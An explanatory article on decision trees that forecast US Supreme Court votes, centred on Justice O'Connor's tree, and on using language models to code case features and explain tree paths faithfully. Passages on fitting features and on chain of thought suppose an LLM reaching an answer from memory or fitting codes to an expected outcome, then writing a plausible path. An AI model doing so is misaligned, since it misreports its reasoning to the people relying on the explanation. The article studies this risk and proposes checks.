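# Decision trees restated by language models: faithfulness in case prediction

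## A tree that predicts court decisions, and three ways a language model can use it

A decision tree is a model that predicts the outcome of a case using a fixed set of questions, where each answer determines the next question. The recorded properties of the case are its *features*, such as the court it came from or the kind of party that brought it. Each question, together with its threshold or list of values, is a *split*. The splits branch out from the first question, the root, and every branch ends at a *leaf*, which contains a predicted outcome. Answering the questions for one case traces one *path* from the root to a leaf.

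Because that path is the entire computation, a person with the tree on paper and the features of the case can redo the prediction in a minute and see which answers led to it. Kastellec's *The Statistical Analysis of Judicial Decisions and Legal Rules with Classification Trees* (2010) quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who gave trees an A+ for interpretability.

People now use large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to produce text, to fill in such a tree's features from case documents, to put its prediction into prose, or to apply the tree to a case. Developers can also train an LLM on explanations derived from a tree. An LLM can write fluent legal reasons for almost any outcome, with or without a tree, so a reader who sees only the finished text cannot tell whether its reasons are the ones that led to the tree's prediction or merely sound right.

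### How a tree is learned from past cases

A program chooses the splits using decided cases whose features and outcomes are known. It compares the splits that the features allow, keeps the one that leaves the outcomes least mixed within the two resulting groups, and repeats the search inside each group. Without limits, this process can grow a very large tree that fits chance patterns in the past cases, so the analyst usually prunes it. For a new case, the tree predicts the most common outcome among the past cases at the leaf that the case reaches.

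Kastellec gives a worked example based on American libel law. A public official who sues for libel must show that the statement was false and that the defendant made it with "actual malice". Kastellec scored both properties on a scale up to 10, set the rule that a defendant is liable when falsity is at least 4 and malice at least 6, added random measurement error, and generated 300 imaginary cases. The defendant was liable in 78 of them. The program first split the cases by whether malice was 5 or less. The defendant was liable in 10 of the 156 cases with malice at 5 or less and in 68 of the 144 with malice above 5.

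The Gini index, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of liable cases. Across all 300 cases, *p* is 0.26 and the index is 0.385. After the split, the two groups have indices of 0.12 and 0.50, and the average, weighted by group size, falls to 0.302. A further split on falsity, at 4.8, completed the tree, which classified 86% of the cases correctly. Logistic regression, the usual statistical method, which adds up a weight for each fact, classified 82% correctly. The tree recovered the form of the rule (both conditions must hold), but because the measurements were noisy, its thresholds were 5 and 4.8 instead of the true 6 and 4.

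Learned trees can also be unstable. *The Pitfalls of Prediction* (2013), from the US National Institute of Justice, describes a tree model that predicts which students drop out of school. Analysts randomly split the records of 16,000 students in half and fitted a tree to each half. Discipline problems looked like the main factor in one tree and grades in the other, yet the two trees were equally accurate. A path shows exactly how one particular tree reached its prediction, but it is much weaker evidence about why students drop out or why judges vote as they do.

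### The Supreme Court forecasting study

In 2002 two political scientists, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn, and two law professors, Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim, set out to predict the outcome of every case the US Supreme Court would hear in the term beginning that October. Their 2004 paper, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, compared a statistical model made of decision trees with a panel of legal experts. Both had to make their predictions before oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question the lawyers.

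The team fitted the trees to all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. For each case they recorded six features:

- the circuit of origin, meaning which of the federal courts of appeals the case came from
- the issue area, such as civil rights or federal taxation
- the type of petitioner, the party asking the Court to overturn the ruling below
- the type of respondent, the party defending that ruling
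- whether the lower court had ruled in a liberal or a conservative direction
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

They picked these six because each was available in advance and plausibly related to the Court's decisions, and they did not try to test a theory of judging. None records a precedent, the wording of a statute or what happened between the parties.

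The model consists of eleven trees. One forecasts whether the Court will rule unanimously in a liberal direction, and another whether it will rule unanimously in a conservative one. If exactly one of them predicts yes, that is the forecast. Otherwise, nine more trees, one for each justice, forecast the individual votes, and the majority of those votes is the forecast for the Court. Some of these trees need the output of others. Justice Souter's tree, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, first checks whether Justice Ginsburg's forecast vote is liberal, so her tree has to run before his. According to the team's website, the Supreme Court Forecasting Project, the fitted model produced liberal or conservative votes, which the team then converted into votes to affirm or reverse. For example, a liberal vote on a conservative lower-court ruling became a vote to reverse.

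### Justice O'Connor's tree

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor sat near the ideological center of that Court, and her vote often settled close cases. Her tree needs no other justice's vote and has only four splits. Lecture slides from an MIT course, edX's *Judge, Jury and Classifier*, spell them out:

1. Was the lower court's decision liberal? If yes, reverse. If no, go to question 2.
2. Did the case come from the Second, Third, D.C. or Federal Circuit? If yes, affirm. If no, go to question 3.
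3. Is the respondent the United States? If yes, reverse. If no, go to question 4.
4. Is the primary issue civil rights, the First Amendment, economic activity or federalism? If yes, reverse. If no, affirm.

The National Institute of Justice's *Decision Tree for Supreme Court Justice Sandra Day O'Connor* (2013) restates this short tree in four sentences of prose that depart from the original in several places. One harmless departure rewords a question as whether the respondent was "an entity other than the U.S. government" and swaps the two answers to match, so every case still reaches the same leaf.

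The prose restates the circuit question less faithfully. It refers to the "2nd District, 3rd District, D.C. or Federal Circuit", but the feature in the study is the circuit of origin. In *What's Law Got to Do With It?*, a response to the study, the law professor Sherry (2004) also reads these four entries in the published figure as circuits. Federal district courts are trial courts, one level below the circuits, and are named after states rather than numbered. A lawyer will correct the error without noticing it. A reader or program that took the words literally would find no case from a "2nd District" and would pass every conservative Second Circuit ruling on to question 3, although the tree stops at "affirm" for those rulings.

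The word "economic" is also looser than the tree's category, economic activity, which the coding scheme keeps separate from taxation and unions. Justice Scalia's tree, which Sherry reprints, lists all three separately. For a conservative Ninth Circuit ruling in a union dispute with a private company as respondent, the tree predicts "affirm". Someone working from the prose could easily call the dispute an economic issue and predict "reverse".

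Sherry supplies an example that is harder to spot. She lists the four splits correctly but later concludes from them that Justice O'Connor favors states' rights and favors plaintiffs who bring civil rights, economic liberties or First Amendment claims "against the United States". Sherry connects this with O'Connor's years in a western state legislature. Most of this account comes from the tree, but the question about the issue applies only when the respondent is not the United States. When the respondent is the United States, the case reaches its leaf at question 3, and the forecast is "reverse" for both a civil rights claim and a tax claim. An expert reader, with no LLM involved, joined two splits that the tree keeps separate when she supplied a motive.

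The tree contains no information about motives, so the temptation to supply them is understandable. Sherry could find nothing that the four circuits in question 2 had in common and suspected coincidence. Martin and colleagues warn against reading the trees causally: a conservative ruling from the Second Circuit does not cause O'Connor to affirm. She tended to affirm such rulings, probably because of how the Court picks its cases, and the program found the pattern.

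### Two affirmative action cases on one path

In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), a white applicant rejected by the University of Michigan Law School argued that the school's consideration of race violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Sixth Circuit had ruled for the school, and Martin and colleagues coded that ruling as a liberal decision in the civil rights area. The answer to question 1 in O'Connor's tree is therefore yes, which leads directly to the forecast "reverse". The case file also records a circuit, a respondent and an issue, but the forecast does not use them.

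The forecast was wrong. O'Connor voted to affirm and wrote the majority opinion. The full model had forecast a 5–4 reversal with her in the majority, but the Court affirmed 5–4. The model predicted the other eight votes correctly, according to the Supreme Court Forecasting Project's page on *Grutter v. Bollinger*. Two of the three experts who forecast the case made exactly the same mistake.

In a companion case, *Gratz v. Bollinger*, white applicants challenged the university's undergraduate admissions policy. All the features that matter to O'Connor's tree were the same, so the forecast was the same too, and this time the Supreme Court Forecasting Project's page on *Gratz v. Bollinger* records it as correct. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, O'Connor explained that she voted differently in the two cases because the undergraduate policy did not allow for an individualized assessment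 of each applicant. The tree has no question about individualized assessment, and two cases with identical features must end at the same leaf, so its correct forecast in *Gratz* did not reflect her reason.

### How well the trees did

Over the term, the model correctly forecast 51 of 68 case outcomes (75.0%). The experts were 83 academics and appellate lawyers, 38 of whom had clerked at the Court. Together they made up to three forecasts per case and got 101 of 171 right (59.1%). Martin and colleagues calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in forty. On the votes of individual justices, the experts were slightly more accurate, at 67.9% against the model's 66.7%, a difference that chance easily explains.

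The two results are consistent because a few justices decide close cases. The model predicted O'Connor, Kennedy and Rehnquist significantly better than the experts did, and this affected outcomes more than its small deficit across the whole bench. O'Connor's own tree was 70% accurate for the term, according to the National Institute of Justice, but its accuracy varied widely by subject. By Sherry's count, the model got 86.7% of O'Connor's votes right in economic activity cases, and the experts got 55.6%. In judicial power cases, which mostly concern technical questions of procedure, the model got 37.5% right and the experts 68.4%, though there were only eight such cases.

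For much of the term, some forecasts on the project's website differed from the trees' forecasts. In a July 2003 notice, the Supreme Court Forecasting Project (2003) traced the error to the computer code that entered each case's features into the model. In one instance, the code had entered a Ninth Circuit case as a Fifth Circuit one. Correcting the error changed the forecast outcome in thirteen cases but did not change the trees. Neither circuit is on O'Connor's list, so this mistake would not have changed her path, but entering a Second Circuit case as a Fifth Circuit one could have flipped her predicted vote. Anyone with the trees and the features could have caught the discrepancy by hand. The team posted the notice only after the term was over, and posted the trees along with the corrections.

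A tree built on six coarse features no longer gives the best available forecast. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a transformer, the neural network design behind LLMs, on fifteen years of Supreme Court decisions, filings and oral arguments. For the term that began in October 2024, it forecast 82% of outcomes and 74% of votes correctly, while the leading crowd of human forecasters reached 76% and 80%. These figures are not exactly comparable with those for the 2002 trees, which did not use oral arguments and were tested on a different term. Still, someone who chooses a tree today probably does so for its path to the prediction, which is useful only if it reaches the reader intact.

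### Accuracy, faithfulness, plausibility and agreement

Suppose a written explanation accompanies the forecast in *Grutter*. The reasons it gives are its *rationale*, whether or not they produced the forecast. There are several ways to judge the forecast and explanation, which can easily do well by one measure and badly by another.

*Accuracy* is whether the forecast matches what the Court did. The tree's forecast was wrong in *Grutter* and right in *Gratz*, and the quality of an explanation doesn't change either result.

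*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes the process that produced the output. "The model forecasts reversal because the lower court's decision was liberal" is a faithful explanation of a wrong forecast, though many lawyers would find it crude.

*Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader, true or not. "The model forecasts reversal because O'Connor is skeptical of racial classifications by government" would satisfy more lawyers than a faithful explanation, but it is false as an account of the tree, which contains nothing about her views on racial classifications. A less obvious failure would be "because this is a civil rights case". Civil rights appears at question 4, where it leads to "reverse", so a reader who checked the explanation against the list of splits might accept it. But *Grutter* never reached question 4, which a reader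 would see only by following the case down from the root.

Agreement with the tree is a separate measure and has two levels. *Label agreement* is the share of cases in which an LLM gives the same outcome as the tree. *Path agreement* is the share in which the splits and answers it states match the tree's path. The civil rights sentence matches the tree's label but not its path. An LLM that forecast affirmance in *Grutter* because the law school considered each applicant individually would be accurate and plausible but would disagree with the tree on both levels. Such disagreement is a fault in a text that purports to report the tree's forecast, but not in an independent prediction.

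Even a perfect match of paths does not settle whether an explanation is faithful. A path can include conditions that the prediction did not need, and an LLM can write out the correct path after reaching its answer another way. Researchers have therefore devised formal tests of faithfulness.

### Three arrangements

In the most conservative arrangement, ordinary code runs the tree and an LLM explains the result. For *Grutter*, the code would supply the outcome, "reverse", and the one split that led to it, and the LLM would turn these into a paragraph for a client or a judge. The code settles the forecast before the LLM writes anything, so label agreement is guaranteed as long as the text states the outcome correctly. That agreement doesn't measure the quality of the explanation. The remaining risk is in the rationale, which may drop a condition, change a circuit to a district, or supply a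 motive as Sherry did. Because the code keeps an exact record of the path, a checker can compare the text with it claim by claim.

Alternatively, the LLM receives the tree as text, along with the features or the case documents, and applies it. It has to answer each question, follow the right branch and report the leaf, so it can now get the outcome wrong as well as the path. *Grutter* is a difficult case for testing this, because an LLM has very probably seen it in training and may have learned how O'Connor voted. The LLM could answer "affirm" from memory and then write a path that fits. Even if it answered "reverse" and wrote out the correct split, that would not prove that the split decided the answer. Many LLMs write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the answer, but how far this text reflects the computation that produces the answer is an open question. An explanation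 here therefore has to be faithful both to the tree's process, which anyone can rerun, and to the LLM's own, which can't be read directly from the text.

A developer can also use the tree only to produce training data. The developer runs it on many past cases, converts the paths into written explanations, and trains an LLM on them. The LLM then forecasts and explains new cases in the same way, without access to the tree. The developer can still run the original tree on a new case and compare the results. High agreement would show that the LLM imitates the tree well on similar cases, but not that it has learned to check the lower court's decision first and ignore the rest of the file when that decision is "liberal". It might have learned the outcomes and the style of the explanations separately.

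An LLM may therefore preserve the tree's reasoning in one of these uses but not in another, and evidence about one use does not automatically apply to the others. For example, an LLM that rarely invents reasons in narration, where it only has to copy a short record, may still invent them often when it must find the path itself. In all three uses, the tree's forecast also depends on features that a person or another LLM has first extracted from the case documents.

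## Turning case documents into the tree's inputs

A forecaster works from a case's documents, mainly the parties' briefs and the lower court's opinion. Justice O'Connor's tree uses at most four values from them: the direction of the lower court's ruling, the circuit, the respondent and the issue. Researchers call converting documents into such values *coding*. A *codebook* sets the rules for coding, including what each feature means, which values it can take and how to treat awkward cases.

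Some of these rules are hard to guess. A case from a state court has not passed through a federal circuit, but Martin and colleagues coded it under the circuit that covers the state. A conservative ruling from a New York court therefore counts as a Second Circuit ruling, and O'Connor's tree forecasts "affirm". A coder who left the circuit blank would go on to question 3 and could end up with "reverse". The team followed a protocol by the political scientist Harold Spaeth to code the issue area and the direction of the ruling, but they dropped three of the term's cases because they could not resolve the ambiguities in coding them.

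### How an LLM codes a case

*Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure, built for Slovak criminal judgments. The prompt contains the codebook, with a description of each feature, the number of values it may have, and the permitted categories or format. The LLM first copies the passage relevant to a feature. The program finds that passage in the original document and gives it an identifier. The LLM then converts the passage into a standard value, so that "Skoda Felicia passenger car" becomes "car". Each value is therefore linked to the passage that supports it.

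For *Grutter*, the passage might be a sentence in the petitioner's brief saying that the Sixth Circuit upheld the law school's admissions policy. Under Spaeth's protocol, upholding the policy counts as a liberal ruling.

A ruling's direction is harder to code than a make of car because it depends on several other facts. If an environmental group challenges a government regulation and loses, the ruling is liberal in one sense (the regulation survives) and conservative in another (the environmentalists lose). Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026), in *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, found that LLMs answer inconsistently when asked directly about such cases. They instead had an LLM extract the issue, the interest at stake, whether the party with that interest had appealed, and what the court did, and a short script then worked out the direction. For example, if a taxpayer appealed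 and the court reversed, the taxpayer won, which the study's codebook counts as conservative.

### Agreement with human coders

LLMs code short, clear texts very well. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) uses a catalogue of 26 *factors*, fact patterns that favor one side in a trade-secret dispute. One factor is that competitors could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart, and another is that the defendant actually did so. LLMs wrote and labeled passages of two to four sentences, and a human who could not see the labels agreed with them on 217 of 220 passages. However, each passage was meant to express one chosen factor, while real opinions are longer and mix many. A simple classifier could also tell the factors in these passages apart almost perfectly from the words alone.

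Westermann, Walker and Savelka (2026), in *Automated Mapping of Legal Criteria to the Texts of Adjudicatory Decisions*, tested LLMs on 50 real decisions in US veterans' appeals over disability benefits. The models had to determine whether the decision maker had found each legal criterion satisfied, and explain why. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that were right with the share of actual positives it found. The models were reporting findings that a judge had already made, which is a different task from coding a pending case, where no one has made the findings yet.

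Knap and colleagues tested harder features on 200 descriptions of drunk driving. Two law students coded each description independently, and another person settled their disagreements to create the reference values. With the first version of the codebook, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra matched the reference values 52% of the time. After the researchers clarified the codebook's definitions and categories, it matched them 70% of the time. Accuracy on the substance the driver had used rose from 40% to 92%, but accuracy on the reason for the police check fell from 22% to 16%.

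The table gives agreement under the revised codebook as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Feature | Two humans | Same LLM, run twice | LLM and reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance used | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Vehicle type | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| License status | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Reason for check | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The weak results can be traced to ambiguities in coding. If a judgment does not mention a license, the coder needs a rule on whether to assume that the driver had a valid one. When police stop a swerving car, the reason could be suspected drunkenness or a traffic violation, and the students disagreed about this too. In a second test, on people who drove despite a ban, the researchers asked explicit questions with fixed categories or formats, and agreement between the LLM and the reference exceeded 0.9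 on seven of eleven features.

Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec provide the evidence closest to O'Connor's tree, since question 1 is about the direction of an appeals court's ruling. They used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight LLM from Alibaba, to code about 440,000 published appeals decisions and compared the results with human codes from an older database, which covers about 23,000 of them. The LLM's direction matched the human code in 82% of cases. Human coders agreed with each other more closely, with pairs scoring 0.89 for direction on Kendall's tau-b, where 1 is perfect agreement. The LLM scored 0.67 against the human codes.

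The human codes also contain errors. Checked against court administrative records, the LLM was slightly more accurate than the human coders in identifying what the court did with the appeal (88.9% versus 88.3%), but much less accurate in identifying the issue in appeals from government agencies (57% versus 83%). LLM coding is therefore good enough for many studies of broad trends. But if the answer to question 1 were wrong in around 18% of cases, many individual explanations would start from a false premise.

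### One wrong value in O'Connor's tree

Suppose a coder records the Sixth Circuit's ruling in *Grutter* as conservative. The petitioner's brief argues for a conservative result from beginning to end, so a careless human or LLM could easily record the direction of the argument instead of the ruling. The case then takes a different path:

1. Was the lower court's decision liberal? The coded answer is now no.
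2. Did the case come from one of the four listed circuits? No, it came from the Sixth.
3. Is the respondent the United States? No, the respondent is a university official.
4. Is the issue on the list? Yes, it is civil rights. Reverse.

The correct value leads to "reverse" at question 1, so the forecast is the same, but the explanation is different. An accurate report of this run would say that O'Connor is likely to reverse a conservative ruling in a civil rights case from outside the four circuits. Every step follows the tree, but the Sixth Circuit made no such ruling. Label agreement cannot reveal the error, because the label is correct. The error also changes the meaning of "reverse" from a conservative vote against a liberal ruling to a liberal vote against a conservative one.

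Now suppose the Second Circuit has issued a liberal ruling and the coder makes the same mistake. The correct value gives a forecast of "reverse" at question 1, but the wrong one sends the case on to question 2, where the forecast becomes "affirm" because the Second Circuit is on the list.

A wrong value for the direction of the lower court's ruling can alter several justices' forecast votes at once, not just O'Connor's. According to Martin and colleagues, this variable appears in the tree of every justice except Stevens.

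Someone who checks only the tree will miss both errors, because the values "conservative" and "Second Circuit" do lead to "affirm". The programming error that caused the Supreme Court Forecasting Project's incorrect postings was of this kind.

### How errors add up along a path

If a coder gets each feature right with probability *q*, and errors are independent, then all *d* features on a path are right with probability *q*<sup>*d*</sup>. The longest path in O'Connor's tree has four splits, so with *q* = 0.95 this probability is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.81. Nearly one in five explanations that follow this path would therefore contain at least one wrong value. With *q* = 0.90, the probability that all four values are right falls to about 0.66. The correct path for *Grutter* uses only one feature, so with *q* = 0.95 the coder gets it right with probability 0.95.

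Independence is a strong assumption, because an LLM that misunderstands who won in the lower court may get several features wrong together, which concentrates the errors in fewer cases. For four features at 95% each, the probability that all are right is between 0.80, if the errors never overlap, and 0.95, if they always do. A wrong value can also be harmless if it doesn't change the answer to the split, so for paths the relevant *q* is the chance of answering the split correctly.

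Errors accumulate in the same way in Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec's results. Their script computes a ruling's direction from four inputs. The LLM chose the right issue area in 90.5% of cases and, where it did, the right interest 91% of the time. Where both were right, it identified the winner correctly 93% of the time. Where all three were right, it correctly identified whether the party in question had brought the appeal 89% of the time. Multiplied together, these rates leave 67.8% of cases with all four inputs right.

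The final direction was still right in 81.9% of cases. In 14.1% of all cases, or about one in six of those with a correct answer, the script reached the right direction from at least one wrong input, as the tree does when *Grutter* is miscoded. In labor cases, the direction was right 67% of the time, but all four inputs were right only 38% of the time. Anyone who measured only the final answer would greatly overestimate how often the stated reasons were true.

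### When the features contain the outcome

Even an accurate value can be unusable for prediction if the coder took it from a document that already reflects the result. Researchers call this *leakage*. A model tested on such values appears to forecast decisions that its inputs already partly reveal.

The Supreme Court Database sets *Lower Court Disposition Direction* by working backward from the Supreme Court's decision. The lower court's ruling gets the same direction as that decision if the Court affirmed and the opposite direction if it reversed. This is sensible for historians, but no one can apply the rule to a pending case. It can also distort training data. When a lower court's ruling was partly liberal and partly conservative, its recorded direction depends on what the Supreme Court later did, so a tree trained on that value learns partly from the outcome it is supposed to predict.

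Martin and colleagues avoided this by coding the issue and the direction from the petitioner's brief. A brief is partisan and may frame the issue to suit the petitioner, but its author did not know how the Court would rule.

Many studies of legal prediction use final judgments instead, because these are easy to obtain and set out the facts clearly. *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models* (Ribeiro de Faria, Xie and Steffek, 2024) used GPT-4 to extract the facts, claims and outcome of each UK employment dispute from its judgment, with the aim of building a prediction tool. But a tribunal can dismiss a claim because the claimant did not attend the hearing, and if the extracted facts mention the absence, they practically state the outcome. Even when the facts don't reveal the outcome, they are the ones the tribunal found and chose to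 report.

The problem also affects *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2024), which covers 174 US opinions on whether police had reasonable suspicion to detain a driver for drug trafficking. An LLM located each court's analysis and conclusion, where judges highlight the facts that support their decision. The researchers then used factors such as nervous behavior to predict whether the court had found suspicion. They measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.66 with an expert's coding, 0.61 when Llama 3 70B coded the same list of factors, and 0.41 when GPT-4o did.

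Gray and colleagues also had LLMs draw up the list of factors from scratch, with a person refining the result. With Llama as the coder, the score fell to 0.46, but a penalized regression did slightly better with the new list than with the experts' list (0.56 against 0.52). The test set had only about 35 cases, so these differences are weak evidence about which list is better. The scores show that an LLM's codes can contain much of the information in an expert's, but they don't measure how well anyone would have predicted the rulings in advance.

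Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, kept the outcome out of the inputs much more strictly. They had an LLM answer a fixed set of questions about each of 835,190 filings and orders in 102,721 US civil cases. For each forecast, they used only what was already on the record, excluding the filing that recorded the result and everything filed on or after its date. They compared each new case only with similar cases resolved before it began, and the test cases all began later than the training cases.

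Under these conditions, boosted decision trees, which add together the outputs of many small trees, correctly predicted for 61% of documents whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. Always predicting settlement would have been right for 45%. Basic features alone, such as the court, the parties and the area of law, gave 58%, so the richer information added only three percentage points overall. The 61% figure is not comparable with Gray and colleagues' scores, which concern a single question with two answers, but it is a more realistic guide to what coded features can predict before a decision.

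### Fitting the features to an expected answer

A coder's expectations can have an effect similar to leakage from the documents. In *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database*, Harvey and Woodruff (2013) found evidence that the issue coders assigned to a case depended in part on how the Court had ruled and on whether the Court was known to be liberal or conservative. The coders tended to choose issues that made the rulings fit the justices' reputations.

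The political science site Good Authority uses *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), a dispute over a joint operating agreement between two newspapers, to show how much the choice of issue can matter. A ruling for the newspapers would count as liberal in a First Amendment case and conservative in an antitrust case. Given such a ruling from the Second Circuit today, O'Connor's tree would forecast "reverse" if the case were coded as First Amendment and "affirm" if it were coded as antitrust. A coder who expected either result could choose a defensible issue code that produced it.

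An LLM that codes the case and applies the tree in one step can also easily fit the codes to an expected outcome. Each piece of text it generates depends on the prompt and the text already written, so if the prompt contains both the documents and the tree, the codes can depend on the forecast they would produce. Writing the codes before the forecast does not prevent this, because an expected outcome can influence the codes without appearing in the text. The answer would then show a valid path through the tree, even though the features were chosen to fit the conclusion.

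Harvey and Woodruff's evidence is about people, so it doesn't show how often LLMs do this. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec saw a related problem while testing their prompts, when the LLM sometimes followed its own sense of what was liberal or conservative instead of the codebook. This happened less often once they removed those two words from the prompt and required the LLM to write out how it had used the codebook's table.

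### Checking the codes

The most direct protection is to code the documents without access to the outcome. The coder should see only documents from before the decision. An LLM coder should also work in a separate step from the forecast, with the codebook but without the tree. An ordinary program can then run the tree on the stored values. Without the tree, the LLM has less opportunity to code a case as "antitrust" because that leads to "affirm". This does not fully blind it in a famous case, whose result it may have memorized in training.

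A second protection is to require a quotation for every value. A program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the document, and a person can judge whether they support the value. But in the study by Knap and colleagues, even with the revised codebook, the LLM's passage overlapped enough with the one humans had marked only 64% of the time. Quotations also help little when the value depends on something the document doesn't mention, as with the driver's license. In the newspaper case, a coder could find a genuine quotation to support either issue.

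In double coding, two coders work independently and a third person resolves their disagreements. This catches errors that the coders do not share. If each is right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no feature and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 9.5% of cases and make the same mistake in 0.25%. Running the same LLM twice is a poor substitute. On license status, GPT-5.6 Terra's two runs agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.90 but with the reference at only 0.51, so they shared many errors. A different LLM or a human is more likely to expose such errors, though two coders can still misread an unclear rule in the same way.

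Checking a single explanation against the documents takes less work than checking the whole file. If a wrong value sends a case down the wrong path, that value must appear at a split on the reported path, so a reader who compares every value on that path with the documents will find the error. In O'Connor's tree, this means checking at most four values, and for the miscoded *Grutter*, checking the first is enough. This check does not cover the coding of the 628 past cases from which the program learned the splits. Errors there could have changed the tree's questions, and neither the finished tree nor the new case's documents would reveal those errors.

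## What a tree's path explains and what it leaves out

Even when every value on a path is correct, some of the answers may have made no difference to the forecast. For example, Justice O'Connor's tree forecasts "reverse" for a conservative Ninth Circuit ruling in a civil rights case with a private employer as respondent. The path has four answers: the ruling was conservative, the case did not come from the Second, Third, D.C. or Federal Circuit, the respondent is not the United States, and civil rights is on the list of issues at question 4. The third answer made no difference, because the tree also forecasts "reverse", one question earlier, when the respondent is the United States. A lawyer who reads all four answers might reasonably think that the forecast depends on who the respondent is.

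A prose version that leaves out the respondent is therefore shorter than the path but not obviously worse. To judge it, we need to know exactly which conditions were necessary for the forecast.

### Minimal and contrastive explanations

Let *v* be the case, *x* any possible case, and κ(*x*) the tree's forecast for *x*. A set *S* of features is *sufficient* if fixing those features at their values in *v* guarantees the forecast, whatever the other features are:

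for every *x*, if *x*<sub>i</sub> = *v*<sub>i</sub> for all *i* in *S*, then κ(*x*) = κ(*v*).

A *minimal explanation* is a sufficient set of features that is no longer sufficient if any feature is removed. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call it an abductive explanation. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a study of small language models, calls it a "minimal sufficient reason". A case can have several minimal explanations of different lengths, so a minimal explanation is not necessarily the shortest one.

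A *contrastive explanation* explains why the forecast was not different. It is a minimal set of features whose values could be changed, with all the others held fixed, to get another forecast. In the Ninth Circuit case, the circuit alone is a contrastive explanation, because the tree would have forecast "affirm" for the same case from the Second Circuit. The explanation identifies the feature to change but not the new value, and changing the Ninth Circuit to the Fifth would not alter the forecast. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) notes this limit for the closely related idea of a necessary reason.

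Every minimal explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If the two shared none, changing only the features in the contrastive explanation could change the forecast while every feature in the minimal explanation stayed fixed. That is impossible, because fixing the features in a minimal explanation guarantees the forecast.

### Four conditions reduced to two

Izza and colleagues give a simple procedure for finding a minimal explanation within a path. Take the conditions one at a time. Free the feature, so that it can have any value, and follow every branch of the tree that the remaining conditions allow. If all these branches end at the original forecast, leave the feature free. If any of them ends at a different forecast, put the condition back. For the Ninth Circuit case, this gives:

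1. Free the direction of the ruling. A liberal ruling leads to "reverse" at question 1, and a conservative one follows the original path to "reverse". The condition can go.
2. Free the respondent too. The United States leads to "reverse" at question 3, and any other respondent leads to question 4, where civil rights gives "reverse". The condition can go.
3. Free the circuit too. A conservative ruling from the Second Circuit leads to "affirm", so the condition must stay.
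4. Put the circuit back and free the issue. A conservative ruling in a tax case with a private respondent leads to "affirm", so this condition must stay as well.

Two conditions remain: the circuit is not one of the four listed, and the issue is on the list. With both held fixed, the next table covers every combination of the other two features that the tree can distinguish.

| Lower court's ruling | Respondent | Tree stops at | Forecast |
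|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Not the United States | Question 4 | Reverse |
| Conservative | United States | Question 3 | Reverse |
| Liberal | Not the United States | Question 1 | Reverse |
| Liberal | United States | Question 1 | Reverse |

O'Connor's tree does not use the study's remaining features, the type of petitioner and whether the petitioner raised a constitutional argument, so they cannot affect its forecast.

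The procedure keeps earlier features free because a forecast may stay the same when either of two conditions is dropped but change when both are. For example, if a rule requires A or B and both hold, either one can be dropped, but the other must then stay.

Under the test as stated in an earlier paper, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), a condition can be dropped if the remaining conditions still contradict every path to the other outcome. O'Connor's tree has two paths to "affirm". One requires a listed circuit and the other an issue off the list, so keeping the circuit and the issue is enough to block both. The direction of the ruling blocks neither, because both paths also require a conservative ruling. A sentence such as "the tree forecasts reversal because the ruling was conservative" would therefore cite a real answer on the path but reverse its effect, since the tree predicts that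 O'Connor will affirm only conservative rulings.

The same procedure works on all five paths. Here "listed" refers to the circuits at question 2 or the issues at question 4.

| Conditions on the path | Forecast | Conditions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal ruling | Reverse | Liberal ruling |
| Conservative ruling, listed circuit | Affirm | Both |
| Conservative ruling, unlisted circuit, United States as respondent | Reverse | Unlisted circuit, United States as respondent |
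| Conservative ruling, unlisted circuit, other respondent, listed issue | Reverse | Unlisted circuit, listed issue |
| Conservative ruling, unlisted circuit, other respondent, unlisted issue | Affirm | Conservative ruling, other respondent, unlisted issue |

Three of the five paths contain at least one condition that the forecast did not need, and the unnecessary conditions vary by path. The circuit is essential to the forecasts of both reversals of conservative rulings but irrelevant to the forecast in the last row, so no one could shorten the explanations by deleting the same question from each.

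### Redundancy in other trees

O'Connor's tree is not unusual, and some trees are much worse. Izza and colleagues prove that a path can be longer than a minimal explanation by any factor. Suppose a court dismisses a claim if it has any one of *m* defects. Each split tests one feature, so a tree must check the defects one at a time, predicting "dismiss" at the first one present. A claim with only the last defect follows a path with *m* conditions, *m* − 1 of them about defects it doesn't have, although the last defect alone guarantees dismissal. With 20 possible defects, the path is 20 times as long as it needs to be. Every tree that applies this rule correctly to all cases, including the smallest, has such a path, because reordering the splits only changes which defect comes last.

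Programs that search for the best possible small tree also produce paths with unnecessary features. One such tree, which classifies tic-tac-toe boards, has a path that tests five squares, although an x in two of them guarantees the result. In the trees that Izza and colleagues examined from two of these programs, OSDT and GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of paths had at least one unnecessary feature. One of those trees predicts whether defendants will re-offend. Like O'Connor's tree, it has five paths, three of which have unnecessary features.

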